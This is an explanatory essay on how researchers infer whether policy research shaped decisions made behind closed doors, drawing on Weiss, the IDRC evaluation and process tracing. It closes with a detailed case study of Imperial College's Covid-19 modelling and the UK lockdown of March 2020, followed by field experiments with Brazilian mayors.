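# How policy research reaches governments when deliberations are closed

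## What influence means, and how it is inferred from outside

Policy research is work intended to inform public decisions, such as evaluations of existing programmes, forecasts, economic models and reports that end in recommendations. Universities, think tanks, companies and government departments all produce it. By 2009 donors were spending more than $3 billion a year on development research alone, according to *Knowledge to policy*, the record of a seminar at the Overseas Development Institute in London. Social scientists have been asking since the 1970s whether policy research changes decisions. The question is hardest to answer when deliberation is closed, meaning that the discussions, drafts and advice stay out of public view while the decision is under way. Cabinets, China's leaders, American security agencies and the companies that build advanced AI systems all work like this much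 of the time.

Typically, a think tank publishes a report urging the government to make AI developers disclose the results of their safety tests, and eighteen months later the government issues a rule that requires roughly that. The think tank tells its funders that the report shaped the rule, but no outsider saw the meetings in between, and the rule has no footnotes. The report may have shaped the rule, but the rule would look the same if officials had thought of the idea themselves, heard it from a company's lobbyist, copied it from another country, or chosen the policy first and then looked for a report to support it.

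Someone who credits research with influence is claiming that a decision, or the way the decision-makers think, would have been different without the research.

### Three uses of research

Much of the vocabulary comes from Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor with a personal interest in the subject. In the 1960s the US government asked her to evaluate a War on Poverty programme. She delivered three volumes and heard nothing back, according to *In Conversation* (Dale 2003), an interview with Weiss and the political scientist Evert Lindquist.

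She had presumably hoped for instrumental use, in which a finding directly changes a specific decision. Weiss came to think this was rare. In a 1979 article, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she listed the conditions it requires. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The research must fit the choices under consideration, and its findings must be clear and strong. They must also arrive while officials are working on the question, make sense to them, and offend no powerful political interest. An outsider can check some of these conditions, such as the dates and the clarity of the findings, but closed deliberations hide whether the findings reached the right people in time.

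Evidence sometimes has a clear and direct influence on a government decision. For example, a formula uses census results to set how many seats each American state gets in Congress. But the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) treats such cases as exceptions, and puts evidence-based programmes at less than 0.2 per cent of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

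Conceptual use is slower. Research changes how officials understand a problem, and that understanding shapes later decisions that nobody connects with any particular study. Weiss called this enlightenment, and wrote in 1977 that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems" (quoted by Conaway in *Research for policy's sake*). They might take five or ten years, or more, to respond to a consistent body of evidence. Weiss also called the process "knowledge creep", which she admitted was mostly a descriptive metaphor, as Daviter (2015) notes in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*. Scholars knew little about the mechanism then, and Daviter thinks they have learned little since. Weiss recognised that partial, oversimplified and plainly wrong ideas reach officials in the same way, and she coined the term "endarkenment" for this.

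One of Weiss's own studies, described in the guest lecture notes *Evaluation's Impact* on MIT OpenCourseWare, shows how hard it can be to identify the influence of research. In the DARE programme, police officers visited American schools for an hour a week to discourage children from taking drugs. At its height, 60 to 80 per cent of school districts ran it. Evaluations found that children who had taken it were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers, but the districts kept running it. Some told Weiss's team that they had never expected an hour a week to change teenage behaviour, and that they valued the chance for children to get to know a police officer. Yet about eight years after the first evaluations, many of the districts she studied had cut the programme back or dropped it. Although her team had interviewed the people who made the decisions, Weiss still gave two explanations. She read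 the change as delayed enlightenment, but she also said that teenage drug abuse no longer felt like the crisis it had been in the early 1980s.

In symbolic use, policymakers decide on other grounds and then use research to justify the decision. Weiss called this political use when the research was meant "to support a predetermined position", and tactical use when, for example, an agency commissioned a study to delay action or deflect criticism. Other scholars prefer the term "symbolic". Weiss told the MIT class that politicians most commonly use research to back positions they already hold. The National Research Council defends the practice, arguing that a politician who cites evidence makes it harder for opponents to ignore evidence, which may leave more room for it over time. Daviter argues that the usual account of political use is too narrow. Rival agencies also use research when they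 fight over control of an issue, and a study can help settle who gets to decide even if it changes nobody's mind about the substance.

These uses are hard to distinguish in practice. Researchers cannot observe an official's thinking, and the National Research Council doubts that officials can separate the uses when they explain how they worked. So even a full archive or a frank interview cannot fully settle how an official used the research.

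### Lindquist's wider definition

In 2001 Lindquist, then at the University of Victoria, wrote a framework for the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. IDRC's staff had been using "policy influence" to mean quite different things, and they needed a common language before they could evaluate it. According to BetterEvaluation, a website for professional evaluators, Lindquist's definition was deliberately broad and had three parts.

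Expanding policy capacities means improving the skills, people and institutions that produce and use evidence. From the start, an IDRC project on poverty in Bangladesh trained officials at the statistics bureau and the planning commission to use its economic tools. Some of those officials' colleagues drew on the project's research when they drafted the national development plan.

Broadening policy horizons means widening the range of ideas that decision-makers know of and take seriously. A fisheries minister in Viet Nam said that an article from an IDRC-supported network had helped him understand how neighbouring countries managed their fisheries and had contributed to new policies for his ministry's sector plan. Willard and Creech (2008) repeat his account in *Public Policy Influence of International Development Networks*.

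Affecting policy regimes means changing the laws, regulations, programmes or institutions that govern an issue. These can change completely while the government stays in office. In her interview with Dale, Weiss gave the example of Ukraine, which had passed at least three major environmental laws based on research that IDRC supported.

Horizons are close to Weiss's conceptual use, and instrumental use would show up in regimes. Capacities are a sensible addition to Weiss's categories, since a ministry that has learned to read economic models will use research that nobody has written yet. The scheme has no place for symbolic use, which is a real gap for anyone judging influence from outside, because a law that cites a study will look like an affected regime whether or not the study affected it.

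A broad definition also makes influence easier to find, and the people looking for it often have an interest in the result. In 2005 a polling firm surveyed 110 coordinators from 80 IDRC-supported networks. About two-thirds of the networks felt they had broadened policymakers' perspectives, and almost half said they had affected policies, programmes or laws. Willard and Creech, who report these figures, caution that the answers were subjective and that the survey did not cover how the influence had worked. They also repeat IDRC's view that research alone seldom changes a law. That view is hard to reconcile with the survey results, unless most of the coordinators meant that they had been one influence among many.

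### The IDRC evaluation

IDRC tried to improve on surveys by using detailed case studies. Its evaluation unit, under Fred Carden, commissioned 25, of which 22 were ready in time to be compared. According to BetterEvaluation's summary of *Issues in assessing the policy influence of research*, the writers followed a common method and mostly came from the country or region they wrote about. Researchers and staff then debated the cases at workshops in Johannesburg, Montevideo, Bangkok and Ottawa, and Weiss and two colleagues at Harvard helped with the analysis.

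The conclusions this study can support depend mostly on its choice of cases. IDRC staff nominated projects that they believed had influenced policy, as Carden (2005) explains in *Making the Most of Research*, a paper for a conference in Dakar. His aim was to understand how influence happens, not to measure how often IDRC achieved it, so the study does not provide a success rate.

Carden's 2005 papers list 22 cases, while IDRC's *Knowledge to policy* (2009), the book that came out of the evaluation, lists 23 projects. The counts most likely differ because one of the 22 case reports listed in the Dakar paper covers two separate mining projects in Peru.

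In IDRC's view, research rarely changes a policy regime by itself. In *Capacities, Contexts, Conditions*, a brief on the evaluation, Carden (2005) calls such change "rare and normally circuitous" and writes that only a few instances can be visibly and directly attributed to research alone. He makes this general remark while describing Lindquist's three types, and the brief gives no count of how many of the 22 cases changed a regime.

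Carden's standout finding from the cases is that personal and professional links between individual researchers and decision-makers were decisive, whatever the formal system of government. By this he means a reputation for good work and a history of useful advice, not only friendship. In Senegal, the government asked a research team to play a central part in writing its poverty reduction strategy, largely because of the lead researcher's standing and contacts.

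This finding calls for caution because staff are likely to remember, and nominate, projects whose researchers were well connected, and the evaluation had no matched set of well-connected projects that had no influence. The term "relationship" is also broad. In *Improving the Influence of Evidence*, Guillot-Wright and Oliver distinguish between a seat on an advisory committee, a few months of joint work, and the long, trusting contacts that some people call professional friendships. They find the literature clear that relationships are central but much less clear about what that means in practice. Even if the finding is right, it is hard for an outsider to apply, because this kind of trust operates through phone calls and private meetings and leaves very little on paper.

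Carden also sorted the projects into five contexts by how much the government wanted the research. His table names 20 projects and shows which context each was in when it started and when it ended.

| Context | The government's position | Projects at start | Projects at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear demand | Wants the research and is ready to act on it | 6 | 8 |
| Interest, but a leadership gap | Thinks the issue important; nobody has charge of acting | 5 | 7 |
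| Interest, but a resources gap | Accepts the need; lacks money or has more urgent priorities | 1 | 2 |
| Neutral | Has no particular interest; the researchers do | 7 | 0 |
| Disinterest | Is pursuing other priorities, and may turn hostile | 1 | 4 |

(The final column adds up to 21 because one Lebanese project, on restoring farmland at Arsaal, won some interest locally and none nationally.)

The fourth row stands out because all seven of its projects began with a neutral government and none ended with one. Four moved into the top two rows, two fell to the bottom, and Arsaal split. Two of the seven were Peruvian mining studies. One found that working at high altitude damaged the health of miners and their families. The health ministry would not accept this, because most Peruvians, including officials, believed that people adapt to altitude. Budget cuts then abolished the institute that might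 have taken up the findings. The other study examined how copper mining affected water supplies, and its researchers sought wide publicity and the support of officials and local communities. A report to an international water tribunal led to findings against a mining company, which changed its practices, according to The Communication Initiative's *Knowledge to Policy*, a summary of the book.

Demand for research tended to be strongest where officials knew least. Carden said in Cabrera's *Impact Interview* that governments readily asked researchers about information technology, which was a new problem for many of them, but were less willing to ask about health or education, where they claimed to know what to do already. By that reasoning, governments should be receptive to research on AI policy.

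Governments that are eager for advice are the most likely to take it up, but also the most likely to have acted without it. In most of the cases where a government clearly wanted the research, Carden found that it was responding to economic pressure. Several governments needed a poverty strategy to receive donors' money. They would have written one with or without IDRC, so the research can only have changed what went into it.

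Of the cases in the evaluation, Viet Nam came closest to a closed system. The head of a central economic institute had asked for the research, and the results "appeared" to serve as a basis for many economic decisions. Although the evaluation had a dedicated case study to draw on, Carden concedes in a footnote that the effect of specific projects there is hard to trace with certainty, because political decision-making is "an opaque and secretive process". He still judges that the Viet Nam work was effective in influencing policy; the doubt is about which project affected which decision.

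### Channels

Research reaches closed deliberations by fairly few routes. Researchers send memos, brief officials in person, sit on advisory committees, or take government jobs and bring their ideas with them. Agencies commission studies and employ staff who read widely. Lobbyists also bring research to officials. According to Weiss, American politicians often prefer lobbyists to researchers because lobbyists' biases are known, they lose credibility if they misinform, and they say exactly which words in the law should change. Other research arrives through newspapers or by word of mouth among people officials already trust. China has a formal channel, the *neican*, a restricted report written for officials or leaders.

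### The missing comparison

Even when the channel is known, a claim of influence requires showing what would have happened without the research, which is harder because no one can observe it. In medicine, a control group provides the comparison, but Siar (2023), in *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence*, argues that experiments do not suit studies of policy influence because an acceptable counterfactual is so hard to establish. That is broadly right for national decisions, but researchers have run field experiments where there are hundreds of similar decision-makers, such as mayors.

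Organisations generally count exposure when they need figures for an annual report. Siar describes a pyramid that an American health research body developed, with awareness at the base (page views, downloads), influence in the middle (media mentions, academic citations) and impact at the top (citations in policy documents, briefings, requests for advice). The Philippine government's main think tank recorded 16,389 downloads by 4,340 people in its 2021 annual report. Chinese institutes count *pishi*, the comments that leaders write on reports. These figures can show that a report reached somebody. Weiss's objection applies even to the top of the pyramid, since an official who had already decided could still cite the research, arrange a briefing and request advice.

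The comparison gets harder as time passes. Siar cites an estimate that research findings take 17 years on average to be used in policy and practice. By then, many other people have given their views. IDRC's *Strategic evaluation of the influence of research on public policy* (2004) notes that a research project's contribution is likely to be smallest when impact finally occurs, which is often when donors assess it.

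Influence is also hard to attribute when several reports make the same recommendation. Suppose three institutes independently recommend a rule and the government adopts it, but would have done so even if any one of the reports had been missing. By a strict test, none of the reports had influence, though the three together may have been decisive. It helps to specify what a report is supposed to have changed. A report might have no effect on whether a rule exists but still bring it forward by a year or determine the size of a fine. Each of these effects is a separate claim and would leave different evidence.

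### Four tests for a single case

Process tracing is the usual method for a case that has no control group. The investigator takes a causal claim about one event and asks what evidence should exist if the claim is true and what should exist if it is false. A piece of evidence may be nearly certain to exist if the claim is true, very surprising if the claim is false, both, or neither. These four combinations give four tests, named by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera.

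| Test | Example, for a report and a later rule | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Officials came to the report's launch | The claim gains a little | The claim loses a little |
| Hoop | The drafters had access to the report's ideas before they settled the text | The claim survives, hardly stronger | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | A leaked email in which a drafter says the report changed her mind | The claim is very probably true | The claim loses little; most such emails never leak |
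| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting record that gives the origin of every clause | The record names the report, and rival explanations fall | The record names other sources, and the claim falls |

Hoop tests are the most useful to an outsider because dates are often public. A report published in June cannot have shaped a text that officials finished in May, unless the researchers had privately shared a draft before then, as they often do. The test therefore depends on when the ideas reached the officials drafting the text, which the publication date only approximates.

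When deliberation is closed, investigators can almost never use the two strongest tests, because governments withhold the drafting records and candid emails those tests need. Such documents emerge, if at all, through leaks, memoirs, court cases and archives. Investigators can still work backwards from the finished rule, looking for earlier texts that contain the same ideas or wording. The evidence they find this way usually falls somewhere between a "straw in the wind" and a "smoking gun", and only a numerical estimate can show where.

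### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how to revise a belief when new evidence comes in. Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator knows only that a report came out and a similar government rule followed. She puts the chance that the report influenced the rule at 30 per cent. She then notices a distinctive phrase from the report in the rule. She estimates the probability of finding such a phrase at 40 per cent if the report had influence and 5 per cent if it had none.

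It is easiest to picture 1,000 cases like this one. In 300 of them the report had influence, and 40 per cent of those, or 120, contain the phrase. In the other 700 it had none, and 5 per cent of those, or 35, contain the phrase anyway. So the phrase appears in 155 cases, and in 120 of them there was influence:

(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77

Her belief rises from 30 to about 77 per cent because the phrase is eight times as likely to appear if the report mattered as if it did not. That ratio determines the strength of the evidence, so the phrase is strong evidence when present, although it would probably have been absent even if the report had mattered.

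Now suppose that she had started from the same 30 per cent and noticed only that the rule does not cite the report. Rules seldom cite think tanks. She puts the probability of a missing citation at 0.90 if there was influence and 0.97 if there was none. Of the 1,000 cases, 270 with influence lack a citation, and so do 679 without:

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.97) = 0.27 / 0.949 ≈ 0.28

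Her belief falls by less than two percentage points. The absence of a citation is almost no evidence against influence, because the citation would very likely have been absent whether or not the research had influenced the decision.

The result depends on guesses, and the least reliable is the 0.05, the probability of finding the phrase without any influence. That probability might be 0.25 if the phrase was already common among specialists, or if drafters who have made up their minds often borrow wording from whatever is on the desk. The same discovery would then raise her belief from 30 per cent to only about 41. A second borrowed phrase from the same page would not justify another eightfold increase, because a drafter who copies one sentence may well copy the next. Before relying on a match in wording, an investigator has to find out who else was using those words and when they started.

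## The Imperial College epidemic model and Britain's lockdown of March 2020

On 16 March 2020 epidemiologists at Imperial College London, led by Neil Ferguson, published an estimate that an uncontrolled Covid-19 epidemic would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain. The same day the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, asked the public to avoid all unnecessary contact and travel. On 23 March he announced a lockdown.

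To outsiders, it seemed that the government had planned to slow the epidemic without stopping it, then reversed its policy because Imperial showed how many people that would kill. INGSA, an international network for government science advice, gave a similar account in its tracker of pandemic decisions. In *Prime Minister issues social distancing advisory, tells Britons to avoid non-essential contact* (2020), INGSA reports that Johnson acted on "expert modelling" which suggested that the new measures could cut deaths from 260,000 to 20,000. INGSA also lists Imperial's paper as a key input to the government's scientific advisers.

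Britain has since made much of the record public, so readers can check this inference against the papers and testimony of insiders.

### What Report 9 modelled

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a computer simulation that their group had built for pandemic influenza. Their paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, was number 9 in a series by Imperial's Covid-19 team. The simulated people lived in households, went to school or work, and met others at random in the community. About a third of simulated infections happened at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere. Each infected person initially passed the virus to 2.4 others on average, a figure the team varied between 2.0 and 2.6. The team assumed that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die, that 4.4 per cent would need a hospital bed, and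 that 30 per cent of hospital patients would need critical care.

The report compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the spread but lets the epidemic continue until enough people are immune. Suppression cuts transmission until each case infects fewer than one other person, so that case numbers fall. The virus returns when the measures stop, so a government has to keep them up, at least on and off, until there is a vaccine.

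| Strategy | Deaths in Great Britain | Peak need for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | Over 30 times the supply of beds |
| Best mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times surge capacity |
| Full suppression: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance everyone, close schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | 1,200 to 4,900 beds, against a surge capacity of about 5,000 |

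The range in the last row depends on how many critical care cases the government waits for before it acts. Distancing would have been in force for roughly three-quarters of the two years. The team left the economic and ethical consequences out of the analysis, apart from remarking that they would be enormous.

Some of the model's assumptions were wrong. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson conceded that the model had probably overestimated the effect of closing schools, that about 3 per cent of infected people had needed hospital rather than the assumed 4.4 per cent, and that the virus had spread faster than the team assumed. Correcting these assumptions would not have made mitigation workable. Projected deaths and admissions are proportional to the assumed severity, so even a disease one-third as severe would have required nearly three times the available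 critical care beds under mitigation.

The report also did not model a lockdown. Its toughest package reduced contacts at work by only a quarter. Ferguson pointed out that this package was closer to what Johnson announced between 16 and 20 March than to the lockdown ordered on 23 March.

### SAGE and Downing Street

Imperial's results reached ministers mainly through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a committee of academics and government scientists. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, led SAGE and carried its advice to ministers. Its specialist subgroups included one for epidemic modellers, called SPI-M-O. Officials attended SAGE to listen and to explain what the government was doing. The organisers repeatedly told the academics to give scientific advice and not to recommend policy.

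At first the government published neither SAGE's membership nor its minutes. One copy of the minutes for 13 March, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2020), is marked "Not to be shared beyond HMG or SAGE participants" (HMG is the government). The decisions came out of private meetings in Downing Street. Even the Cabinet was often sidelined, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*.

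On 29 May 2020 the government published minutes of several March meetings, with the names of junior officials blacked out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a public inquiry with legal powers to demand documents and testimony, later released many more records. By December 2023 it had put some 750 documents online for its investigation of central government, although about 270 were incomplete. Its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, published her findings in *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025).

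### What the advisers knew by early March

The half-million figure was already known in government. SPI-M, the modelling committee that Ferguson had helped to found, had warned of more than 500,000 deaths in a report of 2 March, according to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*. Hallett noted in *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publishing the findings, that governments also knew by then that up to 80 per cent of the population might catch the virus in the worst case. Report 9's figure for an uncontrolled epidemic was 81 per cent.

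The point about hospitals had also been made earlier. On 3 March SAGE considered models of mitigation from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, which had worked separately and reached similar results. According to a summary paper for that meeting, which Ferguson quoted to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, demand for beds in the reasonable worst case would "still greatly exceed supply" whatever the measures achieved. But the label "worst case" made the finding easy to set aside. The minutes recorded that infections and deaths would probably be lower. Ferguson disagreed and thought officials were treating the projections as unlikely.

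Before 13 March, SAGE discussed the timing of measures only on the assumption that the country would mitigate the epidemic. When Imperial showed SAGE more aggressive options on 25 February, Whitty immediately worried that they might push the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when the National Health Service (NHS) is busiest. According to the BBC, Vallance later said that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could produce a manageable wave by adjusting restrictions precisely.

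### From 10 to 23 March

On Tuesday 10 March, Ferguson asked the Downing Street officials at SAGE whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. The minutes, *Fourteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 10th March 2020* (2020), list one such official, an adviser called Ben Warner, and do not mention the question. Later that day Ferguson emailed Warner an Imperial paper dated 6 March, *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020). The minutes of SAGE's *Thirteenth meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus Covid 19* show that it had asked Imperial for work on exactly this subject on 5 March, but Ferguson still bypassed the committee. Counsel questioning Whitty at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) recalled that Ferguson would not have sent the email if he had been satisfied that SAGE was conveying his views properly.

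Ferguson wrote in the email that if the Prime Minister and Cabinet understood the likely deaths and still wanted to go ahead, their plan had "a rational basis", and that shutdowns might do more harm than the disease. He did not ask for a lockdown. His greatest fear was that ministers would choose mitigation, later find the consequences unacceptable, and have to change policy in the middle of a national crisis. The government changed policy six days after the email.

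The modellers argued among themselves by email on 11 March. Steven Riley, another Imperial epidemiologist, had written a paper in which he urged suppression and estimated that 400,000 to 1.7 million people would die if Britain tried to mitigate. Ferguson found some of the paper's assumptions hard to defend and was warier than Riley of scientists advocating a policy. By 12 March Ferguson had begun modelling suppression more systematically, and his team was writing what became Report 9.

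SAGE met again on Friday 13 March. According to its published minutes, *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), there were probably more cases than SAGE had thought, because the data were arriving five to seven days late, and the planned measures might not be enough for the NHS to cope. But the members were "unanimous" that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak.

Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the meeting was at times tense and heated. He recalled asking the NHS England representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios SAGE had reviewed, and getting a clear "No". NHS staff had said this informally, but he had never heard them say it at SAGE before. John Edmunds of the London School had brought a paper on repeated lockdowns and tried to get the committee to discuss it.

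The epidemic was also further along than the available data suggested. On 11 March the most complete case list showed 16 hospital patients whose infections had no link to travel. A partial NHS count for 13 March included 350 Covid patients, but Imperial did not receive it until the 16th. Ferguson later calculated that the 11 March list had missed more than 90% of hospital cases, which put the real epidemic about two weeks ahead of the recorded one.

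On Saturday 14 March, officials asked Imperial for simple slides for Vallance comparing hospital demand under mitigation and suppression. Ferguson sent them that day and believes senior ministers saw them on Sunday morning. On Sunday he also emailed with Whitty and Vallance about how strict measures would have to be to keep critical care within its limits, using results that went into Report 9. He finished the report that day. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that by then he felt the government had in essence already decided. Hallett's report also uses 14 and 15 March as a dividing line in its criticism of the scientific advice, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

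SAGE changed its advice on Monday the 16th. *SAGE 16 minutes* (2020) attributes the change to "accumulating data, including on NHS critical care capacity", and calls for more social distancing as soon as possible. It does not name Report 9, although Imperial had given the report to SAGE and the government earlier that day. The committee also had a joint paper from the modellers, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on behavioural and social interventions* (2020), and a new version of Edmunds's Friday paper. Imperial published Report 9 at 5 p.m.

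The lockdown took another week and depended on newer evidence. On the 18th the government announced that schools would close. On the 20th Ferguson warned Vallance that London's hospitals would exceed their surge capacity within two weeks, and SPI-M-O agreed. The modellers now estimated that the epidemic was doubling every three to five days, rather than the five or six days SAGE had estimated on the 16th. When SAGE met on the 23rd, *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) recorded that the virus was spreading faster than expected and that a high proportion of the public would have to comply with distancing. Imperial presented nothing new at that meeting. Johnson announced the lockdown the same day.

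### How much difference Imperial made

The best argument that Imperial's work was decisive is that earlier warnings had not changed the strategy. For two weeks the advisers had had an estimate of half a million deaths and a paper predicting that hospitals would be overwhelmed. On Friday SAGE was still stressing the drawbacks of suppression, but by Monday it wanted stronger measures immediately. In between, Imperial had given ministers a direct comparison of the two strategies when they needed it, through the adviser they relied on. Even the "No" from the NHS came in answer to Ferguson's question. Imperial's figures had also just become worse. Ferguson and colleagues explain in the report that earlier planning had assumed half as much demand for critical care. The team adopted the new estimate of the share of patients needing it only on 14 March, after talking to NHS England.

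However, Imperial was one of several sources that supported the same conclusion. The London School's simpler model gave very similar results, and Edmunds was pressing for repeated lockdowns before Report 9 existed. The NHS knew how many patients it could treat, hospital admissions were climbing, and most of Europe was already closing down. Without Ferguson's group, the government would still have had the London School's projections and, within days, the same figures from hospitals.

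That makes it very likely that Britain would have abandoned mitigation anyway. Imperial probably affected when it did so, and a small change in timing mattered a great deal. In a further statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson estimated that infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days. At a doubling time of four days, starting measures two days sooner means starting them when the epidemic is about 30 per cent smaller. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. If the slides shortened the government's debate by even a weekend, they may have had a very large effect, but no released document establishes that they shortened it.

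Different pieces of Imperial's work also had different kinds of influence. The slides and the Sunday emails look like instrumental use, since they addressed a specific choice while ministers were making it. The models that Imperial and the London School had been showing SAGE since February had a more conceptual effect, because officials learned from them to judge each option by the number of beds it would require. The published report came too late for either. Ferguson said it was mainly meant to teach the difference between the two strategies, and he wrote it partly because of public pressure on the government to release its modelling. In Britain it was mainly used to explain and justify a change that ministers had already made, which is close to symbolic use, although Johnson cited SAGE that day, not Imperial.

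The case that the Imperial model influenced the lockdown itself is weaker. Ferguson believes the forecasts for London were pivotal, but other groups had sent similar ones, and he says he took no part in the government's decision.

### The view from April 2020

Imperial had real influence on British policy, and the fear of overwhelmed hospitals drove the change in that policy. An observer in April 2020 could have found both points in Report 9, which stated that its results had informed British policy in the preceding weeks.

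She would have wrongly assumed that the findings reached the government on the day they were published. She could have avoided this mistake, because a government can hardly read a 20-page paper at 5 p.m. and remake national policy the same evening. Either ministers had seen the results earlier or the paper was not the cause. There was another clue in the report, where the Imperial team wrote that it had reached its conclusion about Britain only "in the last few days", with new evidence from intensive care and from the NHS. She would probably also have thought that the half-million figure was new, that one model had caused the change in policy, and that the Imperial team had used it to recommend the lockdown of 23 March. The new measures did resemble Imperial's proposals, but she could not have known that they also resembled other people's without seeing the London School's unpublished papers.

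Even the most careful research could not have uncovered Ferguson's email to Warner, the "No" from the NHS, or the weekend slides. The Inquiry did not publish the paper attached to the email until July 2025, more than five years after Ferguson sent it.

Anyone who waited for the minutes in May would have avoided some of these errors but, with no other source, might have made the opposite one and concluded that Imperial had hardly mattered. The minutes of 16 March cite "accumulating data" but not Report 9, and those of 13 March show the committee in agreement.

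### Weaknesses in the inquiry's evidence

The account of the "No" on 13 March comes from a statement Ferguson wrote three years later, and the minutes do not record it. He is candid about gaps in his memory of other meetings. He also plays down his own report's influence, which makes him more believable than most researchers are about theirs. But by 2023 critics were calling Report 9 alarmist, so Ferguson had reason to minimise its role in the lockdown.

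Institutions also had interests. The Government Office for Science, which Vallance had headed, urged the Inquiry not to focus narrowly on the period before the first lockdown, arguing that the better-informed decisions later in the pandemic held more useful lessons (GO-Science, 2024). That may be true, but the Office's advice had also looked worst in the early period.

Hindsight affects both the witnesses' testimony and the Inquiry's conclusions. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup, testified that it was clear by February that the epidemic would overwhelm the NHS, according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. The Inquiry concluded that by 13 March the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than earlier estimates, but SAGE's minutes for that day record only that there were "probably" more cases than expected. Documents from the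 time are a better guide to what people believed, though they can complicate anyone's account. Ferguson's email of 10 March supports his claim that he raised the alarm, but it also shows that he was unsure whether shutting the country down would be worth it.

Even these documents have flaws. The restricted copy of the minutes for 13 March reads "we are further ahead" on the epidemic curve, while the published version reads "we may therefore be further ahead". SAGE acknowledges that its lists of the officials who attended are incomplete, so it is harder to establish who heard what. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 October 2023* (2023), Martin Reynolds, who ran Johnson's private office, had mainly been able to see emails he himself had sent. Counsel also asked him about a March 2021 Downing Street policy on WhatsApp messages, which came a year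 after the lockdown.

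## Experiments with Brazilian mayors and American cities

The records of the Covid-19 Inquiry could not establish whether Imperial's slides made Britain change its policy sooner, partly because there was only one British government to study. Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, each with an elected mayor who has wide powers over local taxes, schools and health. If researchers randomly choose which mayors receive a piece of research, the mayors who receive it and those who don't should be alike on average in every other respect. Researchers can then attribute any later policy difference too large to be chance to the research, without knowing what was said in the mayors' offices.

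*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that trains mayors and lobbies for them. Together the experiments covered 2,150 municipalities. One measured changes in policy, and the other whether officials wanted research and believed it.

### The reminder letters

In October and November 2016, newly elected and re-elected mayors came to Brasília for a training convention. The researchers randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors whose municipalities had between 5,000 and 100,000 people and invited them to a session on raising local tax revenue.

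A Brazilian instructor spent half an hour telling the mayors about trials of a simple policy, sending taxpayers a reminder letter, and then took questions for 15 minutes. In Peru, for instance, a plain reminder had raised tax compliance by 10 per cent, and a letter adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20 per cent. The mayors left with a printed brief.

The session drew 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls and reached at least one official in 81 per cent of them. In the uninvited group, 31.7 per cent of officials said their municipality used reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

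They could not get that number by comparing the mayors who came with those who stayed away, because a mayor who chooses to hear a talk about tax may be more likely to send letters anyway. Instead they compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. That gap was about 4 points. If the invitation worked only through the session, the whole gap came from the 38 per cent or so who attended, and the effect on each of them must have been larger:

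4 / 0.38 ≈ 10

The assumption is nearly right. The researchers later emailed the brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, but few opened it.

The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to about 21 points. Three other results make a real effect more likely. Mayors and tax officials, analysed separately, gave similar answers. The session had no effect on the use of electronic procurement, which the instructor had not discussed, so the invited municipalities were not just giving more flattering answers about everything. Tax officials whose mayors had attended also had more accurate beliefs about how well reminders work, so the information had apparently spread inside the town hall.

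It is less clear what persuaded the mayors. Some may have learned only that reminder letters existed, or begun to think more about tax. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The experiment therefore measures the influence of the session better than that of the findings.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the session changed policy in any one municipality. If the mayors who attended were otherwise like the uninvited group, about 42 per cent of their municipalities used reminders, and about 32 per cent would have done so without the session. So when a mayor attended and the municipality was later sending reminders, there was about a one in four chance that it was doing so because of the session. An outsider who knew both facts would probably have credited the session.

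### What officials would pay for a study

The other experiment, on early childhood development programmes, involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities at 14 of the confederation's meetings in 2017 and 2018. Working alone on a tablet, each official first guessed how much such a programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the result of a real trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States.

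Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could use them to pay to see the result. The official named the highest price they would pay, and the tablet then drew a price at random. If the drawn price was no higher than the bid, the official paid the drawn price and saw the result. Bidding honestly was the best strategy because the bid determined whether the official bought the result but not how much they paid.

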